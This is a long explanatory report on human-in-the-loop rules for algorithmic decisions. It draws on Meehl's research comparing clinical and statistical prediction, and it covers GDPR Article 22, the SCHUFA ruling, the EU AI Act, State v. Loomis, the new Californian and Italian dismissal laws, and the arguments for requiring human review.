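# Human-in-the-loop requirements and the weight they give to human judgment

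## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must make, approve or be able to change an individual decision to which an algorithm contributes. The algorithm may be anything from a points table added up by hand to a machine-learning model. Courts, welfare agencies, police forces, hospitals and employers use such tools to estimate how a particular person will behave or fare, and they act on the estimates. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human involvement in these decisions is valuable, but psychologists who compared people with formulas began to doubt this before electronic computers existed.

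### The positions a person can hold

An American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have a risk score, which estimates the chance of trouble if the defendant goes home and often comes with a recommendation. New Jersey's courts adopted one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in 2017. The judge still makes the decision, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes the tool's developer, Arnold Ventures, as saying that judges need not follow it.

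A court using the same score could involve a person at other points. It could have the tool draft each order and a magistrate sign or refuse it. It could let the orders take effect automatically while an officer monitors them and stops any that look wrong. Or it could automate the whole process and give a detained defendant the right to ask a person to review the decision afterwards. Similar arrangements exist or have been proposed elsewhere. Doctors can choose whether to consult a diagnostic tool, and the European Commission's 2021 draft of its AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acted on them. Pilots monitor an autopilot, and several data protection laws let people contest a decision that a machine has already made.

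The effect of a human-in-the-loop requirement depends heavily on what happens if the person does nothing. A judge who is given a score must still reach a decision. When an officer only watches the algorithm, or only hears appeals, its output stands until somebody objects. In the case of appeals, the defendant has to object, and may lack the means or the knowledge to do so. The person in the loop also needs enough time to act. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control of the car less than one second before impact, leaving a human formally in charge who could do nothing about the crash.

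Crootof and colleagues deliberately define a human in the loop broadly, as anyone who takes part in "a single, particular decision" together with an algorithm. Writers on automation often distinguish people in the loop, who help to decide, from people on the loop, who oversee the process, and people off the loop, who take no part. Crootof and colleagues count overseers as in the loop. They would arguably also count a person who hears a challenge to the decision, provided that the review comes before the decision takes effect. Green's term, human oversight, is somewhat narrower, since it refers to human judgment when the algorithm produces its prediction.

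The broad definition does not require the person to be useful. Other scholars deny that someone who approves outputs without examining them is in the loop at all. Crootof and colleagues include such people because they want to study what laws actually do, and laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. That seems the better choice here, because if only effective reviewers counted as humans in the loop, human review would be effective by definition.

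The definition draws attention to the last person in a chain, a drawback its authors admit. A lift has no human in the loop if its task is to travel to the selected floor, but it has one if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, the people who chose the factors in a pretrial score and set the threshold for "high risk" affect every defendant the tool assesses, yet a rule about who signs the order does not apply to them.

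### Three kinds of rule

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate human oversight of public-sector algorithms or give official guidance on it, and sorted them by the principle each emphasised. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions, meaning those that take effect without any real human involvement. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Some of the twenty forbid such decisions by default, and others allow them with safeguards. Twelve explicitly give the person affected a right to human intervention after the decision, so having a human in the fourth position, hearing appeals, can be enough to comply.

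Fourteen documents insist on human discretion, which assumes that a person makes the decision with advice from a tool. One is a law, three are policy guidance, and ten concern risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare, where vendors, agencies and courts answer worries about a tool by pointing to the person who uses it. For instance, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives its child welfare staff a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The county expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because, it said, staff were willing to use their own discretion.

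The remaining seven demand "meaningful" human input. Their drafters had noticed that an agency could avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm's output. Later guidance and scholarship call this standard meaningful human involvement.

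These counts describe Green's collection of documents and are little guide to the proportions in law worldwide. Green searched recent legislation, the academic literature and the news, then added documents about two kinds of tool because the tools were controversial. Those additions account for most of the group on discretion. More importantly for this report, the documents appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that a human reviewer protects either. When they cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually do so to express a reservation. Green calls the belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively an "uninterrogated assumption" and would make agencies produce evidence for it before they adopt an algorithm.

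### Clinical and statistical prediction

The assumption would need little defence if people predicted better than formulas do. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, examined whether they do in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of combining facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table of past rates, combines them. Both methods can use the same types of facts, so a formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn, and someone making a clinical judgment can consider a test score.

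The earliest comparison concerned parole, a decision similar to pretrial release. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled. He counted how many of 21 factors, including age, type of offence and previous record, were in each man's favour. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the tally in predicting who would succeed and markedly less accurate in predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the tally gave an answer for everyone. The results look closer in Recht (2025), *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, which gives figures for two psychiatrists. Of the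 men the tally marked as likely violators, 51 per cent did violate parole, compared with 30 per cent of those marked by one psychiatrist and 51 per cent of those marked by the other.

By 1954 there were about twenty such studies, and according to Grove and Meehl, the formula did at least as well as the clinician in every one. Some of the formulas were crude. A 1941 scale for predicting who would recover after electroshock treatment for schizophrenia added up 30 ratings, including a psychiatrist's view on whether the patient had an anal or an oral character, with weights that its designer had assigned by judgment. The scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52 per cent. In other studies the clinicians had more information than the formula used. In 1943, college counsellors predicted freshman grades from an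 interview and a thick file of tests, while an equation used an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors matched the equation for women and did worse for men.

Four decades later Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the literature on human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Their 136 studies covered medical and psychiatric diagnosis, treatment outcomes, success in training and employment, parole violation, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. The human judges ranged from complete novices to medical subspecialists, and experience made little or no difference. In most of the studies the human had all the information the formula used, and more. Grove and Meehl, who describe the same analysis, counted a gap as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between hit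 rates of 50 and 60 per cent. By that standard 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the person. Those eight had no task or profession in common. Recht reports a similar result from a second meta-analysis, published in 2006, in which 52 per cent of 48 predictions favoured statistics, 38 per cent were about even and 10 per cent favoured clinical judgment.

In nearly half of the 136 studies, human judgment was about as accurate as the formula, so other merits of a human decider could justify keeping one. Expense might favor the formula, since Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as a clerk with a formula.

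A simple sum does so well partly because it weighs the same facts the same way every time, while people weigh them differently from one day to the next. Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), argued that even formulas with equal weights beat clinical intuition at predicting a number from other numbers. Recht gives a more general reason. Group together all the defendants whose recorded facts are identical, and let *q* be the share of them who go on to miss their court date. Suppose the penalty for each prediction *p* is the square of its distance from the outcome, with 1 for a missed date and 0 for an appearance. The average penalty in the group is then *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best possible prediction is the group's own rate. A person who works from the same recorded facts can match that rate but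 cannot beat it, and a table of past cases is a good way to estimate it as long as the future resembles the past.

The argument also implies that Meehl's result applies only when there is a short list of possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, and predictions are scored by their average over many cases. Recht calls the game "rigged" because anyone who accepts these conditions has more or less agreed that statistics will win. The conditions suit predicting whether a defendant will return to court better than deciding whether to release him, because a judge may also care what a month in jail would do to his children, and the penalty formula has no term for that. Formulas also become outdated as populations change. Meehl never proposed eliminating clinicians, and he thought them indispensable for open-ended questions.

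### Two levels of weight

Most of this research compared human judgment with a formula, whereas a human-in-the-loop requirement combines them. Grove and Meehl often heard the suggestion that one can use both. They answered that the two methods disagree in a sizeable percentage of cases, and that a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. One result has to prevail when they disagree, and human judgment is given weight in that decision at two different levels.

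The first kind of weight is the weight human judgment gets within the decision itself. Suppose a risk score puts a defendant's risk at 20 per cent, the judge's own estimate is 60 per cent, and the judge settles on 50 per cent. The judge has then given three quarters of the weight to their own estimate and one quarter to the score. Whether the judge's share is too large depends on how accurate each estimate is and on what the judge knows that the score leaves out.

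Grove and Meehl offer a way to check whether people improve on a formula by departing from it. When the person and the formula agree, they are equally accurate. If people were right more often than not when the two differed, they would beat the formula overall, and in the studies they generally do not. So on the whole, their departures from the formula cannot be helping. Departures that rest on a rare and decisive fact may still be sound, but inconsistency in the others may outweigh their benefit in the totals. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds. They provisionally advised keeping the override, a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, but setting a high threshold for it.

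At the second level, the rule-maker decides that a person must have the last word. Such a rule doesn't specify how much weight the score should get. A judge may give it all the weight or none, so the legislature has in effect delegated that choice to the judge. Meehl's book ended with the opposite position, at least for prediction: "always the actuary will have the final word."

A rule can give human judgment the right weight even if a reviewer does not, and the reverse can also happen. A legislature may have good reasons to leave release decisions to judges, such as the need for someone to be accountable for a jailing, but a particular judge may still override the risk score too freely and detain people who would have returned to court. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release. In other cases, a reviewer may give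 private impressions only the weight they deserve, or none, while the rule requires human approval of thousands of routine outputs to which no reviewer has anything to add. Such a rule requires too much human review, which causes delay, adds salary costs and gives people misplaced reassurance. Evidence that reviewers defer to algorithms therefore does not rule out that the rule-maker overrates reviewers' judgment, and a record of bad overrides does not show on its own that judges should no longer make the final decision.

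## How the requirement entered law

### From Paris to Brussels

The oldest such rule in data protection law is Article 2 of France's law of 6 January 1978 on data processing, files and freedoms, which covered decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person's character. Administrators and private bodies could not base one on the profile alone, so a bank could use a profile if it also considered something else. Article 3 let people find out and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

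Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate the person, for instance their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. There were two exceptions. A company could automate a decision about a contract if the decision gave the customer what they had asked for, or if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance for the customer to put their point of view. A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it included safeguards.

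The European Commission explained the rule in the memoranda to its drafts. In 1990 it argued that people have an interest in taking part in important decisions about themselves, and that they lose this influence when powerful institutions decide based on a "data shadow". In 1992 it added that the output of sophisticated software looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. The Commission concluded that human judgment must have its place, and that an employer should not, for example, reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test.

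So the drafters were thinking about the weight people give to machines. Neither of their reasons requires the person to be the better judge, and Meehl's book was by then almost forty years old. Adding a person to the process also leaves much of the 1992 concern unaddressed, because that person may be inclined to believe the computer too.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and kept its structure. Under Article 22, people have a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right now applies even if the processing doesn't evaluate the person. The exceptions grew to three: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on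 consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

Recital 71, the part of the preamble that explains the article, gives two examples of what the article covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and electronic recruitment without any human intervention. Under the recital, companies should also use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. These duties concern the quality of the algorithm, and the regulation contains no similar duty about the quality of the human who intervenes.

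Governments outside the EU copied only parts of the article. Green found default bans on solely automated decisions in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa, while Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda allowed them with protections. Brazil's 2018 data protection law provided for review by a natural person. Amendments removed that requirement within a year, so a Brazilian company may answer a request for review with another automated process.

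### From "solely" to "meaningful"

The word "solely" limits these laws in two ways. In courts and child welfare agencies, where algorithms have caused the most public anger, a person usually makes the final decision already, so a ban on solely automated decisions changes nothing, as Green points out. Elsewhere, a staff member's token approval is enough to avoid Article 22 if it is read literally.

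Regulators tried to close this gap before the GDPR took effect. In February 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued final guidelines requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The guidelines also require the reviewer to have authority and competence and to consider all the relevant data, and later guidance repeated these requirements. Under the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, likewise wrote that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it".

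This is the legal origin of meaningful human involvement, and it shifted attention from whether a person was present to what that person could do and did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said a specialist team had looked at each case, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that the team's part in several dismissals was little more than symbolic. They noted that Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had and that nobody had spoken to the drivers.

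The standard is hard to check from outside, however. A reviewer who studies every file and agrees with an accurate tool each time leaves the same record as one who clicks "approve" without reading the file. The Information Commissioner's Office has warned organisations that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate a genuine assessment, their decisions may count as solely automated. A cautious company could respond by keeping better notes, or by encouraging its staff to disagree more often, since an override would help show compliance whether or not it was correct.

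### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to lenders. After a lender received a woman's score and turned her down, she asked SCHUFA for details of the calculation. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

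The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender to whom SCHUFA sends it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's decision counted. The applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how the score worked, and the agency would have no duty under Article 22 to give one. The judges also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can infringe it even if nobody has objected.

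The judgment covers decisions that a human formally makes. If a loan officer signs the refusal but nearly always follows the score, the decision may still be SCHUFA's. The Court did not say how strong that reliance has to be.

The test depends on how much weight the lender gives the score, not on the lender's reasons. Suppose one bank follows the score because it has checked thousands of past loans and found that its staff's adjustments made the predictions worse. Another follows it because its staff are busy. Both draw strongly on the score, so Article 22 applies to both in the same way, despite the first bank's evidence. Either bank can still automate the decision under one of the exceptions, with safeguards.

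### Oversight in the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems used in making them. The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Its human oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including tools that sort job applications, evaluate employees, score consumers' credit, determine eligibility for public benefits or assess suspects.

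Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. This turned the Commission's 1992 concern into a legal duty, but the duty covers only awareness, and experiments on algorithmic advice are needed to find out how much awareness helps.

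Article 26 requires deployers to assign the oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Santaniello (2025), in *Lavoro e AI, il licenziamento non vale se l'algo è scorretto*, explains that an employer who uses such a tool to evaluate or dismiss staff must arrange the supervision and tell workers and their representatives about the system beforehand. The employer also remains responsible for every decision the system supports.

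The Act requires that somebody be able to intervene, but not that a human make or approve each decision. A deployer could arrange this by having one trained employee monitor thousands of automated outputs. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. The final text kept the two-person check from the Commission's draft, so nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities that find it disproportionate.

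Article 14 warns against trusting a system's output too much but not against trusting it too little, so an overseer who routinely overturns good recommendations still satisfies it. The Act comes closest to requiring evidence about people in its annex on technical documentation, where providers must include an assessment of the oversight measures their system needs. Certain deployers, mostly public bodies, must also describe their oversight arrangements when they assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Neither document has to show that decisions are better with the overseer than without.

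None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026/1744), came into force on 27 July that year. According to Interris' *Competenze e governance dell'IA* (2026), it defers the duties for the listed uses, which include employment and credit, to 2 December 2027. Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028.

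### Two attempts to loosen Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, an organisation has been able to make significant decisions about people by automated means on any ordinary legal ground for processing data, as long as it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the result, and gives them access to human intervention. The old restriction now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data.

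The British law also put the regulators' word "meaningful" into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers may specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify. Meaningful involvement matters less in Britain than it used to, because for most decisions it now determines only whether an organisation owes the person the safeguards, not whether it may automate.

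The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a separate omnibus bill on data law. It would replace the right in Article 22 with a statement that companies may make solely automated decisions only in the three excepted situations. Under the present text, a loan applicant can object that automation is not "necessary" for the contract because a bank employee could decide instead. The proposal would settle this argument by allowing the contract exception whether or not a person could have made the decision.

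This bill, which would change Article 22, is still only a proposal. It is separate from the omnibus on AI, which is now law. In *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, a commentary on Italy's new employment rules, Dagnino treats the EU's simplification plans as a future threat to existing protections and national law as a possible barrier to those plans.

### Judges, commanders and doctors in the United States

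The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its rules each apply to a single field, and two of the earliest came from state supreme courts reviewing criminal sentences. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores and left it entirely to them to decide what "proper consideration and appropriate weight" meant.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court examined the matter in more detail in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the likelihood of a new arrest, rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, that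 a score based on data about groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

The court upheld the sentence but set conditions on using the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is a trade secret, that the score describes groups, and that some studies had found that it classified a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which helped persuade the supreme court that the score had not been decisive.

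Green objects that a score has no use if it may inform a sentence but not alter it. The score adds nothing when the judge would have reached the same result without it, and a judge who lets it change the result breaks the court's rule. The court did allow judges to consult the score when they choose conditions of probation or look for low-risk offenders to divert from prison. But choosing whom to divert means deciding who goes to prison, and the court had ruled out using the score for that. The objection seems right about the length of a sentence and exposes a contradiction about diversion. The ruling also provides no way to detect the influence it forbids. Judges cannot easily tell what sentence they would have chosen without seeing the score, and listing independent reasons afterwards is not hard.

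American policy on weapons has avoided a strict human-in-the-loop requirement in the sense used here. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The judgment can consist of deciding where and when to deploy a weapon, without anyone approving each target. But the directive requires more evidence than most civilian rules do. Developers must test how a weapon performs in conditions like those of its use, operators must be trained, and the controls must be understandable to them.

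Several states have passed laws on health insurers' use of software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Doctors were often in the loop already, but the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits the use of an algorithm to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and to exercise independent medical judgment.

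The Californian law lets insurers approve care automatically and requires human review only before a refusal. A reviewer can therefore overturn the software's refusals but not its approvals. This makes a mistaken override less worrying for patients, although it still costs the insurer money. Even if reviewers are no more accurate than the software, the legislature can defend the rule on the ground that wrongly refusing treatment is worse than wrongly approving it. The articles in the GDPR and the AI Act do not limit human intervention to one direction in this way.

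### The new rules on dismissal and discipline

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a previous version in 2025 (Fisher Phillips, *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had called it the first law of its kind in the country (California Senate, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). In its June analysis for legislators, *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that automated systems find patterns at a scale far beyond human capacity, but called it hazardous to rely on them for life-changing decisions without proper safeguards.

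CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the bill's text and amendments, which set two tiers of rules for employers. An employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must have a human corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee receives a written notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

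The weak point is what counts as corroboration. The human may rely on personnel files, managers' evaluations, witness interviews and similar material, but also on "data that was collected or used to produce" the output. A warehouse system might, for example, recommend dismissing a packer because she scans too few parcels an hour. Her manager could check the scanning records, see that the figure is correct and confirm the recommendation. This would catch a miscalculation, but not a faulty scanner or a month spent training new staff, because the records would show only the same low figure. A manager who treated the records as independent support for the recommendation would be counting the same evidence twice, an error called correlation neglect.

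The California Legislature's *SB 947*, an analysis of an earlier draft, describes a stricter requirement. The human reviewer had "to conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information even when an output only assisted a decision. The final text omits both the independent investigation and the wider trigger. Legislators also replaced "worker", which had included independent contractors, with "employee", and removed "deactivation" from the list of decisions that need review. The law therefore probably doesn't cover drivers who work for a platform as contractors, like those in the Amsterdam case.

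The Act's enforcement provisions still give the rule some force. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The Act does not define "primarily", so courts will have to decide how much reliance requires corroboration, much as European courts must with "draws strongly".

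Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 applies from 23 October and places its requirements on the person who decides rather than on the procedure. According to Legal 500's Italian-language summary, *IA E Lavoro* (2026), Article 41 bars employers who use AI from relying solely on automated processing for final decisions about discipline, performance assessment, or starting, changing or ending employment. A natural person must make the decision with power that is "effettivo e autonomo" (effective and autonomous), and the employee cannot waive this requirement, even by consenting. On request, a person must explain the decision intelligibly, including the main factors and how far the AI system influenced it.

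A decision that breaks the rule is void. For a dismissal, this is a much heavier consequence than a $500 penalty, so employers have good reason to prepare. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* advises them to make sure the decision-maker can understand the information behind an output, consider the individual's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. It also advises them to document what that person actually did, since a formal approval may not be enough.

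Article 41 does not apply to searching for and selecting job candidates, even when the system excludes someone from the next stage. Dagnino traces this exemption to objections raised while parliament was examining the draft. He calls it pragmatic, because screening applicants is one of the main ways employers currently use AI without human involvement. But he also finds it hard to justify, since an applicant loses the job whether the rejection comes at the first stage or the last. He asks whether an employer could let the software eliminate everyone but two finalists and then have a person choose between them on the software's recommendation. He considers the change modest for the decisions the article does cover, because Article 22 of the GDPR already restricted them. The decree mainly stops employers from relying on the GDPR's exception for contracts.

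Both laws require employers to prove that they followed a process. A Californian employer must be able to show that someone corroborated the output, and an Italian employer must be able to show that a person with real authority decided. Neither has to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, and the same is true under the GDPR, the British Act, the AI Act and the rulings in *Loomis* and SCHUFA. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises a similar concern about recent state laws on government AI in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, where he fears that policymakers will confuse human presence with human judgment. He wants agencies to test whether their staff can still detect a system's failures after long use. No law described here requires an employer, a court or a lender to test its reviewers in this way.

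## The reasons given for requiring a human

Lawmakers, judges and scholars have given four main reasons for requiring a human: people catch an algorithm's errors, they can treat each case individually, somebody must be answerable for the decision, and judgment by a machine offends human dignity. Testing reviewers matters a great deal if their job is to correct errors, and much less if they are required for one of the other reasons. Official documents often fail to separate the four, so a finding about how often caseworkers miss errors can seem either to defeat the requirement or to be irrelevant to it. Research could test all the premises of the argument about errors, but only some premises of the other three.

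### Catching the algorithm's errors

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells a story that makes a good case for human review, though Huq (2020), who retells it in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that it misleads. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance and lost it because an automated background check, which gathered data from the web, wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

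The argument from errors needs three empirical premises: the algorithm makes mistakes, a reviewer can tell them from its correct outputs, and her corrections outweigh the mistakes she adds. Taylor's case shows that a tool can err and that a person can notice, but not that reviewers improve decisions overall. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 of those errors but also reverses 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions adds 45 mistakes, more than she removes.

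Suppose a tool's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer reverses a share *c* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct decisions. She reduces the number of errors only if *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*). If the tool errs in 10% of cases, she must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If it errs in 2%, she must be more than 49 times as likely. The more accurate the tool is, the better she must be at telling its wrong decisions from its right ones. This calculation gives all errors equal weight. A legislature that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful approvals, as California's did for health insurance, would give wrongful refusals more weight.

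Green doubts that ordinary staff can do this. Agencies tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their employees, then ask those employees to check its predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

An agency could limit review to people the tool refused, or refused only narrowly, so that the reviewer cannot wrongly overturn an approval. Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, objects even to this version. People like Catherine Taylor, whom the tool wrongly refused, will appeal, but so will those he calls Elizabeth Taylors, whose claims it rightly denied. Who appeals may depend more on wealth, knowledge and social class than on the merits of the case, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell honest claimants from the rest. If the reviewer mistakenly reverses a refusal, a needier family may go without the benefit or, in a bail case, a released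 defendant may commit a violent crime.

Huq adds that the law often lists the facts that count, which leaves an applicant with no new reasons to offer. This doesn't fit Taylor's case, because she was complaining about an incorrect fact, not a missing one. But he thinks the state owed her "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". He tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets common standards of performance. Repairing a database, unlike repairing one file, removes the fault and so helps everyone whose record is wrong.

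That seems right as a long-run policy, but Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime. An agency can also learn from individual complaints that its records are bad, and Huq acknowledges that reviews might help diagnose such problems alongside audits.

Some of the firmest defenders of human judgment do not rely on the argument that humans catch errors. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, find that argument plausible for now but expect that it "will wear thin as technology evolves".

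### Treating a case as an individual one

A reviewer who forecasts no better than the tool might still offer individual judgment, which the tool cannot. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes an ideal of individual justice, under which each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects to predictive algorithms in courts because they draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas law has traditionally drawn its credibility from carefully evaluating the particular person.

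One argument for requiring a human starts from the moral premise that the state owes people a decision on their own merits. It also assumes that algorithms can decide only by comparing someone with past cases. Its empirical premise is that the human required by law will actually look at the person. For example, two defendants of the same age, with the same charge and record, may get the same pretrial score. If one of them missed an earlier court date because he was in hospital, and the tool records only that he missed it, a judge can ask him why.

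Huq answers that good human judgment also generalises, and that designers can give an algorithm details about the individual. A judge who thinks an unemployed young man is likely to flee, for example, is placing him in a group. Governments act on population-wide evidence when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and Huq sees no obvious reason to treat predictions about bail or parole differently. The comparison is imperfect, because a seat-belt law burdens everyone alike, while a judge who uses a risk score detains some people and releases others.

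He gives more weight to an objection about decisions that judge what someone has already done, and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on those odds that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen turns out to be another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Unlike the owner's evidence, hers depends on the screen's actual colour.

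Suppose software flags a driver for fraud only because his trips resemble those of past fraudsters. It would have flagged him even if he were honest, so a penalty on that basis gives drivers little reason to be honest. Huq thinks this problem is limited because governments mostly use these tools to make predictions. But the new Californian and Italian laws cover workplace discipline, which usually concerns past conduct. Even there, the objection is a stronger reason to require better evidence than to require a human decision-maker, because a video or witness statement bears on what the driver did whether a manager or a machine assesses it.

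Another version of the argument concerns values. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi argue that relying on machines favours whatever is easy to count. For example, a college could choose students most consistently by grades and test scores alone, but it may also want someone with an unusual life or a class with varied interests, and none of these aims always takes priority.

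Sentencing is harder still. The question of guilt can have a correct answer, but the right length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for, so there may be no such thing as an accurate sentence. Even a prediction of reoffending has no fixed answer to match, because the sentence itself helps to determine whether someone reoffends, through training in prison, the influence of other inmates and the opportunities available on release.

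Huq agrees that machines are currently unfit for decisions with an ethical element, so the dispute is largely about how many decisions have one. He thinks machines could plausibly handle welfare determinations, hiring and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing. Solove and Matsumi think admissions, credit scoring and sentencing all involve values that compete with accuracy.

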